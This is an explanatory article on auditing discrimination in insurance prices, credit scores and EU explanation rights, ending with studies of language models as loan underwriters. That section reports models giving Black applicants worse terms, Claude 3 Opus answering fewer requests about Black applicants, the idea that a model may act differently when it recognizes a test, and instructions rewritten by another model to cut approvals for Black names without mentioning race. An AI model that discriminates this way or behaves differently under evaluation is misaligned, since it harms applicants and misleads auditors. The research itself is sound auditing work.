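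Fabris and colleagues did not name the companies. A journalist for AlgorithmWatch repeated the method and named four: Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te. Two of them replied. Genertel denied using birthplace and said that invented details produce a profile that matches nothing in its databases, which can affect the price. This doesn't easily explain why the driver born abroad was quoted a higher price, since both drivers in each pair were invented, though it might explain some odd quotes.

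Mps said that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and on quieter roads, and so have fewer accidents. If that were the main reason insurers used birthplace, foreign-born drivers should have paid less than natives of Milan who still lived there, but across the nine companies they generally paid more.

Some insurers had already changed their practices under legal pressure. Linear, which Enwerenezor sued in 2012, stopped using nationality after a court decree in 2018. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit with 7,680 queries in January 2024 and found that birthplace still affected quotes. The foreign birthplaces tested were Morocco and China, whose citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in Italy. The cheapest quote for drivers born in Morocco was a median of €125 higher than for drivers born in Milan,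 and the average of the five cheapest was €252 higher. For drivers born in China, the differences were €103 and €128. The median difference between women and men was again zero.

The larger amounts show that the authorities' requests had not ended the practice. They are not evidence that surcharges had grown, because the countries and driver profiles were different. Rondina and colleagues also cite a 2021 EU directive that bars surcharges for nationality, though an insurer might argue that birthplace is not nationality.

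The second audit covered more traits. The average of the five cheapest quotes was a median of €99 higher for drivers with no qualifications than for drivers with a master's degree. Insurers already ask for age and the test held it constant, so the researchers' suggestion that education may stand in for age is unconvincing.

The website blocked the software the researchers used to collect quotes, so they entered some requests by hand and dropped several values of the original traits to save time. A company can make an outside test slow and expensive even though the test doesn't require its cooperation.

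### Premiums and payouts in American neighborhoods

American insurers don't ask for race, so a tester can't change it on a form. Investigators have compared neighborhoods instead. A 2015 study by the Consumer Federation of America found that premiums in mainly African-American neighborhoods were 70 percent higher on average than elsewhere. An insurance trade association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk". ProPublica set out to test that claim in *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*.

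Fabris and colleagues cite academic studies that had disagreed. A 1998 study of Missouri found no sign of higher insurance profits in zip codes with more minority residents. A 2007 study of Los Angeles collected 836 quotes, changing only the zip code. After allowing for risk, it found higher premiums in neighborhoods with more poor or Black residents.

ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports examined California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states whose regulators had data on claims payments by zip code, according to Associated Press (2017). For each zip code, the journalists compared the price of liability insurance, which covers harm to others, with the average amount insurers paid out in claims, as the St. Louis American explained.

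Suppose insurers pay out an average of $200 per car in each of two zip codes, but charge the same kind of driver $500 in one and $600 in the other. Payouts do not explain the 20 percent difference in price. If the average payout in the second zip code were $240, it would explain all of the difference.

ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reported that some major insurers charged as much as 30 percent more in minority neighborhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. Consumer Reports (2017) named Allstate, Geico and Liberty Mutual among them. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 insurers studied charged at least 10 percent more in zip codes where most residents were minorities.

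An industry group called the findings flawed. The comparison does have a weakness, because it uses average payouts for a whole zip code, and a single insurer's customers may differ from their neighbors. If a company's customers in a zip code cost it $240 per car, it could justify a higher price there even if the average for all insurers were $200. This defense is much weaker for Illinois as a whole, since 33 companies can't all have attracted worse-than-average customers unless the remaining insurers had unusually good ones. But the average is also a poor guide to what a careful driver costs in each area, and the study priced policies for drivers with similar safety records.

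### British prices by name and postcode

In March 2022, Citizens Advice, a British charity that advises people on debt and other problems, reported an "ethnicity penalty" in car insurance. One of its two sources of evidence was spending data from more than 18,000 people who sought help with debt in 2021. People of color in this group reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. The pattern remained when the charity controlled for sex, age and income, according to Hann, Lynn and colleagues in *Discriminatory Pricing*.

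Citizens Advice also commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to carry out mystery shopping in summer 2021. The shoppers requested quotes for two cars in postcodes with different ethnic compositions, and varied the customer's name. The name made no statistically significant difference, but the postcode did. The charity put the gap between areas at £280 a year, measured from the average price in the postcode with the fewest people of color.

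The mystery shopping combined both kinds of test. The result for names suggests that insurers did not guess a customer's ethnicity and charge more for it. The test left open whether postcodes acted as a proxy for ethnicity. A white driver in one of the expensive postcodes would also have paid the higher price.

In LBC's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the Association of British Insurers replied that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same if all other rating factors are equal. The mystery shopping supports this statement, but it doesn't address the complaint about postcodes. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* lists reasons location might affect claims, including traffic density, road design and local repair prices.

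The charity could not test those reasons because it had no claims data. People in debt are also unlike drivers in general, and the £250 figure did not account for where they lived or what they drove. Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* describes the research as exploratory. The charity's follow-up report, *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year*, argued that the pricing could amount to indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act even if insurers did not know anyone's ethnicity, and urged the regulator to act against firms that couldn't explain the differences.

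### The regulator's six million policies

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers' conduct, asked the major car insurers how they avoided unlawful discrimination. They said they neither collected nor used data on ethnicity, and the FCA saw no indication of illegal pricing. It then examined their prices itself. Reynolds pointed out in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the regulator could use data representative of the wider market.

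In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues mainly analysed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. The policies did not record ethnicity, so the researchers used the 2021 census to find the ethnic make-up of each customer's local area, which typically has 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They estimated how premiums varied with the share of minority residents after controlling for the insurer's expected claims cost, the customer's age, whether the area was urban and several features of the policy.

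Premiums were much higher in areas with more minority residents, but so were expected claims. The last column of the table shows the part of the premium that the controls did not explain, relative to a hypothetical all-white area.

| Area | Minority residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
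| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

In Luton, the gap before these adjustments was almost £300. Barakov and colleagues suggest that the remaining £28 could reflect operating costs, extra caution where insurers have little data, or risks that the expected claims cost leaves out. They could not tell which, because they did not have the insurers' full algorithms.

The main weakness is that the expected claims cost comes from the insurers' own models. Suppose cars in two areas each cost £400 a year in claims, but an insurer's model wrongly predicts £500 in one area. The insurer adds 20 percent to its predictions and charges £480 and £600. A regression that controls for predicted cost would attribute the whole £120 gap to risk, although the areas are equally risky.

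The researchers therefore compared expected with actual claims. The gap was roughly constant across the nine-tenths of areas with the smallest shares of minority residents, so a large error like the one in the example seems unlikely there. It was somewhat wider in the remaining tenth, mainly because of a few extreme values. But actual claims costs were missing or zero for 53 percent of policies, and the researchers could not use them in the main regression. Areas with many minority residents were also underrepresented in the data.

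The study is good evidence that most of the gap between areas matches differences in claims, and it uses far better data than Citizens Advice had. It is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong with the rest of the gap. An area average may also hide differences between neighbors. If the unexplained average of £28 in Luton fell only on minority residents, they would each pay about £65 extra, assuming that the insurers' customers there resembled the local population. Even where prices match claims, a court could still ask whether insurers had a fairer way to measure the same risks.

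### *Huskey v. State Farm*

Outside evidence has also helped two homeowners sue an insurer over how it handles claims, rather than over underwriting or prices. Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, and Riian Wynn joined the following March. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), they describe State Farm as the largest US provider of homeowners insurance and allege that its claims process discriminates against Black customers. They blame software that screens claims for possible fraud.

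Neither had access to that software. Their statistical evidence came from a YouGov survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners insured by State Farm. According to Bailey, in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, Black and white customers reported significant differences in how long payment took, how much paperwork they had to provide and how often they had to deal with the company. State Farm denies discriminating.

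On September 11, 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall allowed part of the case to continue. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports her finding that the homeowners had plausibly connected State Farm's policy with the racial disparities. She dismissed two claims under other parts of the Fair Housing Act but kept one because she considered home insurance sufficiently related to the sale of housing. She also rejected, at that stage, State Farm's argument that a federal law protecting state insurance regulation barred the suit.

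At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible. The survey can't show that software caused the delays, because Black and white customers may have had different kinds of damage, or human claims handlers may have treated them differently. The homeowners need State Farm's records to tell these explanations apart.

Evidence-gathering has been slow in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. A February 2024 order, listed on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case, limited the first phase to algorithmic tools that separate simple claims from complex or possibly fraudulent ones. The judge handling the evidence wrote that neither the homeowners nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The order left data on customers' claims for a second phase.

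On January 14, 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois granted State Farm a protective order, which limits what the other side can demand, and denied most of the homeowners' request for more evidence (*Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). As of February 19, 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the court had not certified a class.

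## The SCHUFA judgment and the European right to an explanation

The homeowners suing State Farm need a judge's permission to find out how its software works. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision from the company that made it, without going to court first. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. How much the right helped loan applicants depended on which company counted as making the decision when one calculated the score and another refused the loan.

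### How the score reaches a lender

A German bank that receives a loan application usually asks SCHUFA for the applicant's score. SCHUFA, the credit bureau whose plan to study social-media data collapsed within days in 2012, compares the applicant with people who had similar records and sends the bank a number for how likely the applicant is to pay. The bank then accepts or refuses the application.

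SCHUFA argued that it made no decision because it only supplied information. The argument mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA made no decision, it owed applicants no such information. The bank might owe them that information, but it didn't have it.

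According to Blasek (2025), German credit bureaus had to use scientifically recognized methods, such as logistic regression, and SCHUFA opened its methods to outside experts and the supervisory authority. But Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the score formula, the weights and the comparison groups were trade secrets, and that secrecy took priority over transparency. Anyone with the weights can interpret a logistic regression, so this kind of score is opaque to applicants because the law lets bureaus withhold the weights.

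### Why producing a score can be a decision

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, decided *OQ v Land Hessen* in 2023. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which elements it had used or how it had weighted them.

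OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner sided with SCHUFA in June 2020, and OQ challenged that decision in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

In its ruling of December 7, 2023, the CJEU considered the three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble extends the term to measures that significantly affect someone, and the judges considered it broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.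 For the third condition, the judges relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden court that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The CJEU also reasoned from the law's purpose. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank would generally be unable to give one. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The judges therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

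This answers SCHUFA's argument well, but it makes a score's legal status depend on how the lender uses it. Suppose bank A refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with scores below 90. Bank B also considers income and savings, and refuses 450 of every 1,000 applicants with scores below 90 and 300 of every 1,000 with higher scores. SCHUFA sends both banks the same score. That score clearly counts as a decision at bank A, but perhaps not at bank B, and the judges set no threshold. Applicants who see only their own refusal cannot tell which kind of bank refused them.

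### What follows under Article 22

Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects. It has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a data controller
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

The Wiesbaden court identified section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act as the only German law that might authorize SCHUFA's scores. It doubted that this section was enough, partly because the section regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 is compatible with EU law, but said that if it is not, SCHUFA would have no legal basis under it and would be breaking the prohibition. A bureau could still try to rely on the first exception, but it would have to show that its score is necessary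 for the contract and not merely useful.

A law that authorizes scoring must also provide safeguards. These include appropriate statistical methods, steps to correct errors and prevent discriminatory effects, and the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The judges did not say how a bureau should measure discriminatory effects.

The court's reasoning extends beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that companies often use AI systems as they use credit bureaus, to prepare decisions that someone else makes.

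### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA judgment established who owes an explanation but not what it must contain. That second question reached the CJEU from Austria in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it.

The company sent CK information, including a score, which suggested that her credit was very good. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more.

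CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert said it had to give her the personal data it held on her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

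The CJEU took a different approach on February 27, 2025, holding that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, but a company must still explain its model, however complex it is.

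An invented example shows why a formula may not help. A company estimates the chance that a customer will pay as:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.2 + 0.03 × age + 0.4 × years at address − 0.7 × recent credit inquiries))

Suppose a company requires a score of at least 80 percent for a contract, and a 25-year-old who moved a year ago and has three recent inquiries gets 56 percent. Most people could not work out from the formula why they failed, but they could understand that with one inquiry instead of three, they would have scored 84 percent and got the contract. The CJEU suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough.

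Such an explanation is easy to understand, but the company can choose which one to give. The same customer would also have passed, with 81 percent, after four years at the address or at the age of 65. All three explanations are true, so a company that would rather not discuss age can mention inquiries. Lenders that use attribution methods to select reasons for US denial notices have similar freedom.

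In CK's case, the judges also held that if the company had used one profile for the phone operator and shown CK another, she was entitled to see the real profile and learn why the two differed. But they did not make the expert's list of other people's scores part of the explanation. An individual therefore has a right to a true account of the decision, but may not get the data needed to verify it.

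### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further details. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same rule applies when the information concerns other people. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

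This gives someone other than the company a chance to inspect the model, much as a protective order allows a US court to handle confidential evidence. It also makes the German ruling of 2014 hard to defend as a general rule. But the official who receives the formula has to understand it well enough to judge whether the company's simple explanation is accurate. The judgment provides no test for that, and FinRegLab found in its experiments that explanation tools often disagree about the same applicant.

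### German courts ask for proof of a refusal

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, first debated a bill to replace section 31 on May 15, 2024. The bill would have strengthened consumers' rights and kept names, addresses and social-media data out of credit scores, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) described a provision of German law that set requirements for transparency and the use of data. People still had to enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

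Many people sued SCHUFA, and the courts focused on the words "draws strongly". In June 2025, the Nuremberg appeal court held that a mere possibility that a score influenced a contract was not enough (OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025)). In July, the Munich appeal court took a similar view and refused to forbid scoring unless the claimant described a decision that rested largely on the score (OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025)). Another Bavarian court was more generous to the person scored, requiring an account of how each input affected the score and with what weight, and rejecting trade secrecy as a defense.

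The Federal Court of Justice ruled on four such cases on October 21, 2026. SCHUFA had sent the claimants tables in 2023. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) describes these tables as listing the claimants' scores, rating levels, estimated probabilities of payment and the types of data used. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more. The federal judges overturned those rulings and sent the cases back.

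*SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the judges held that a credit bureau does not owe a detailed explanation for every score it produces. The claimant must prove that the score was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as a refused contract. But if SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company soon made an unfavorable decision, courts will presume that the score was decisive. Where a claimant does have a right to an explanation, SCHUFA's 2023 tables were not enough to satisfy it. The Dresden court must decide how much more SCHUFA has to disclose.

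The presumption is sensible because applicants cannot see a bank's refusal rates, but it does not help people who want to check a score before they apply. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), criticized the rulings as a dangerous precedent that attracted little attention because SCHUFA was already replacing its old model.

### SCHUFA's new score

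SCHUFA introduced that replacement in March 2026. The new score is a scorecard with twelve criteria, down from about 100 in the old model, and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 candidates, according to BIIA, an industry trade association. Biallo (2026) reports that, according to SCHUFA, age, origin, sex and name are not among them.

SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that consumers and companies now see the same number. People can add up their own points and see which criterion lost them the most points. This is far more information than OQ received, and it shows that a bureau can publish how it calculates a score and still sell the score.

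But many companies don't use the new score yet. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 percent of the companies that had used the bureau's older industry-specific scores had switched, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval first.

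SCHUFA also runs other models, including a separate score for mortgages that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed in September 2026 (Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). The bureau rejected the accusation that it was less transparent than it claimed (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). Still, a customer might see a good published score and then be rejected because of a different one, much as CK was in Vienna. Under the CJEU's reasoning, that customer could demand an explanation of the score the lender relied on.

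Consumer advice centers also heard from people whose scores had dropped sharply in the changeover although their behavior had not changed. Vzbv collected these reports between March and May 2026. They are weak evidence that the new score is worse, because any new formula lowers some people's scores, and people whose scores rise have little reason to complain. Finding out which score is better would require comparing both with later defaults, ideally for each group separately.

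### What reasons reveal about discrimination

A Finnish case shows when an explanation of a single decision can expose discrimination. In 2015, a credit company refused a man credit for building materials he was trying to buy online. He had no record of payment defaults. The company had scored him partly on his sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence, using statistics about how often people in each group failed to pay. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

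Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 (case 216/2017) that this was discrimination. The company had not examined the man's own income or finances, and the tribunal did not accept other people's payment records as a substitute. It prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if the company continued. In US insurance, by contrast, an insurer can often defend a variable under the actuarial standard by showing that groups have different average costs.

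The score used protected traits directly, so one applicant's points were enough to prove the case. An honest explanation in the form the CJEU described would have revealed the discrimination immediately, because it would have told the applicant that he would have passed if he had been a woman.

Proxies are harder to detect from an explanation of one person's score, even when the scoring method is fully transparent. Like a US denial notice, the explanation can truthfully cite a recent move without showing that this criterion lowers immigrants' scores more on average. Detecting that difference requires comparing the scores of many people whose origins are known or can be estimated.

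European law makes it difficult to compare outcomes across racial groups. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions, and estimating race from names and addresses could fall under the same ban. A bureau that must prevent discriminatory effects may therefore lack the data to find them. Outcome tests would not have helped CK, because a company can approve every group at the same rate and still refuse one customer because of a mistake in her file.

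### The AI Act's duties for credit and insurance models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply to the model as a whole. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud. Systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance are also high-risk. The category does not include car insurance, although much of the outside testing in Europe has examined car insurance prices.

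Developers of high-risk systems must:

- use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination
- document the system's design, its testing and its accuracy, including its accuracy for particular groups
- make the system record events automatically while it runs
- design it so that a person can understand its limits, resist the temptation to trust it blindly, and override its output

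The duty to examine data for bias comes closest to an outcome test. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which addresses part of the problem with Article 9. But the Act sets no limit on the gap between groups and does not require a search for a less discriminatory model. Representative data alone would not prevent a large disparity.

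Before selling or using a credit or insurance model, the developer must do a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For these models, developers do the assessment themselves, without an outside auditor. Supervisors can later demand the documentation and the data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. That is potentially more access than the New York regulator needed for its study of Apple Card, but supervisors have to choose to use it.

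Lenders and insurers that use such a system have separate duties to assign trained people to oversee it and to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask them to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to the lender, while the SCHUFA judgment concerns the credit bureau, so a rejected loan applicant may eventually be able to question both. The new Consumer Credit Directive also gives borrowers a right to an explanation from lenders.

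The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Even then, either of two rules could exempt some scores, including SCHUFA's new one. The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and whether a short table of points does so is debatable. It also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their developers significantly change the design.

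## Language models tested as loan underwriters

Researchers now run paired tests on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word from huge collections of text. A lender can paste an application into one, ask whether to approve it and get an answer in seconds, without fitting a model to any past loans. Tests of language models are harder to interpret than tests of lenders' scores, because lenders build scores for a single purpose, such as predicting default, while developers build language models to handle almost any text.

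### The 2024 mortgage experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran what they call the first audit of this kind in finance, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They drew 1,000 real mortgage applications from federal disclosure records for 2022 and made six copies of each. The copies differed only in the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score, which the researchers set at 640, 715 or 790 because the public records omit it. In April 2024, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer.

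The model approved 96 percent of the applications labeled white and 87 percent of those labeled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also proposed interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for applications labeled Black. Labeling an application Black lowered its chance of approval about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score.

Both gaps were larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, Black applicants were 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved, and their interest rate was 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

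Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also replaced the race label with a name or a city. In other runs, they kept the label and added an instruction about discrimination.

| What the model received | Approval gap for Black applicants | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race label | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Typically Black or white name, no label | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
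| City with the state's largest or smallest share of Black residents, no label | −0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 points |
| Race label, with an instruction to "use no bias" | About 0 | +0.14 points |
| Race label, with an instruction to obey fair-lending law | −2.4 points | +0.25 points |

The plain instruction, "Use no bias", worked surprisingly well, but both instructions also changed credit decisions for white applicants. The plain one lowered their interest rates by 0.11 points. The legal one raised their rates by 0.18 points and cut their approval rate by 4.2 points.

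Bowen and colleagues gave the same applications to seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight proposed higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval gap ranged from zero to 32 points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant. An auditor who examined only the answers would overlook this difference, just as one who compared only insurance prices would overlook missing quotes.

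### Measuring gaps in a model's answers

An auditor can apply the usual measures to a language model's answers, but has to choose the right one for the question. In the main experiment, the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.87 ÷ 0.96 = 0.91, which passes even the stricter limit of 0.90. The standardized mean difference (SMD) in interest rates is 0.352 ÷ 1.02 = 0.35, which exceeds the limit of 0.30. These limits help judge whether a neutral rule has a serious disparate impact. But the applicants in this experiment differed only in race, so a lender that followed the model's advice would be treating people differently by race even if the results met both limits.

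As in car insurance, a paired test can miss a gap that an outcome test finds. Bowen and colleagues matched another 1,000 mortgages to the borrowers' real credit scores and repayment records. Without any information about race, GPT-4 Turbo proposed rates 0.30 points higher on average for the Black borrowers. Controlling for credit score, debt and loan size relative to home value removed most of the gap. When the researchers disclosed the borrowers' race to the model, a gap of 0.43 points remained after the same controls.

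Black borrowers in this sample did not miss payments significantly more often than white borrowers, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra charge was not a response to risk. This is only modest evidence, because the sample was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

Equal approval rates can also come from a model that doesn't distinguish between applicants. One of Meta's models approved every mortgage in the 2024 experiment, which gives a perfect AIR of 1.00. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that anyone can download on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Many gave nearly every applicant the same answer, and with the default way of presenting the data, none predicted better than a simple logistic regression.

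In the same study, some models approved creditworthy men and women at rates that differed by up to 17 percentage points. Chance alone could explain these gaps. Random guesses produced gaps of 38 points in the German data and 35 in the American data, and the test sets contained only about 200 and 290 people.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) corrected another error, which arises when an audit compares many groups. An auditor might use the difference between two identical runs as the measure of noise for the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups. If each group's approval rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs will differ by about 2.3 points on average. The highest and lowest of the six groups will differ by about 5.1 points, 2.25 times as much, even though the model treats every group alike.

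### Newer studies and null results

The models in the 2024 experiment are now several generations old. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found similar problems in several open models, which approved minority applicants less often or offered them worse terms than white applicants with identical finances. Adjusting the models' internal processing reduced the average gap in loan terms between Black and white applicants by about a third, and by up to 70 percent in the worst cases.

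Two studies from 2026 found no significant gap. In one of them, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favored the white name and 10 the Black name. The margin of error is therefore about 0.6 points, so the test would have detected a gap as large as the 1.3 points that names produced in GPT-4 Turbo.

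Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

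The lending ratings were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending rankings were not. The study also used only 12 basic loan applications.

Both 2026 studies signaled race only through names, and in 2024 names had much smaller effects than an explicit racial label. The 2026 results are encouraging for names in short, standardized applications, but they do not prove that the newer models would ignore race if a document stated it.

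### Racial information inside a fair-looking model

Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, also looked inside Gemma 3, which processes text in 48 layers. Each layer turns the text into a new list of numbers. At each layer, the researchers calculated the average difference between the numbers for applications with Black names and those with white names. The difference grew through most of the model and nearly disappeared in the last layer.

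They then added multiples of this difference to the model's internal numbers as it processed 32 applications with white names that it had previously approved. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Subtracting the difference when the model processed refused applications with Black names produced few approvals.

No applicant can alter a model's internal numbers, so this experiment shows how racial information could affect a decision, not how it normally does. As a check, the researchers also altered the numbers using differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller, so the check doesn't fully separate the effect of race from the effect of the size of the change.

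In a second experiment, closer to what could go wrong at a lender, the researchers had another language model rewrite Gemma 3's instructions to lower approvals for Black names. The most effective instructions were to favor applicants whose name and region resembled those of successful past borrowers, with no mention of race. Under these instructions, Gemma 3 approved 37.6 percent of new applications with white names and 10.0 percent of those with Black names. Another of the four attempts produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points, so the method does not always find such instructions.

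Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. A paired test can still show whether a lender's current system treats applicants differently based on their names, but the result may not hold after someone edits the model's instructions.

### Wording and the order of applicants

Unlike a conventional score, a language model's assessment can change with the format of an applicant's data. When Azime and colleagues presented the same applicants as lists of data and as ordinary sentences, both accuracy and the gap between women and men changed. No format was consistently best.

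Vohra and Ravikiran found that the newer models were more stable. Rewording the instructions in two ways had no measurable effect on the racial gap in hiring. However, the models tended to rank the first applicant listed slightly higher. This effect was about twice as large as the biggest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally. The models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or between similar neighborhoods, so the ties are not evidence that they handle race with special care. The researchers had to mix stronger and weaker applications to learn anything from the rankings. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently than it would in real use.

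The choice of names can mislead an auditor. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, found no significant disparities in four open models and traced one apparent pattern to a single name. It recommends using several names for each group and reporting the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### No list of variables and no loan history

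Upstart's monitor could check every input to the company's model as a possible stand-in for race. A language model that reads letters or bank statements has no fixed list of inputs to check, because any phrase might affect the answer. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) tried another kind of check on a system that turns insurance records into text, uses a language model to convert the text into numbers, and predicts prices from those numbers.

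The researchers added a race label, or an irrelevant detail such as the customer's favorite color or height, to each of 100,000 policies. Neither should change the price. If a favorite color changes it as much as race does, the system may be reacting to any unfamiliar text rather than to race. The researchers also worsened the customer's claims record, which should raise the price, to check that the test could detect a real effect. They recommend fixed templates for the text, rules to keep out protected traits, and tests like this one before use. A fixed template restores something like a list of variables, but it removes much of the advantage of using a model that can read anything.

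An auditor looking for a less discriminatory alternative usually can't retrain a commercial language model without a suspect variable, but can compare different instructions. One candidate is "Use no bias", which is easy to add. To recommend it, an auditor would need to know whether the model predicts repayment as well with it as with the original instructions. Bowen and colleagues' study doesn't show this, because they compared the model's rates with later missed payments only under the original instructions.

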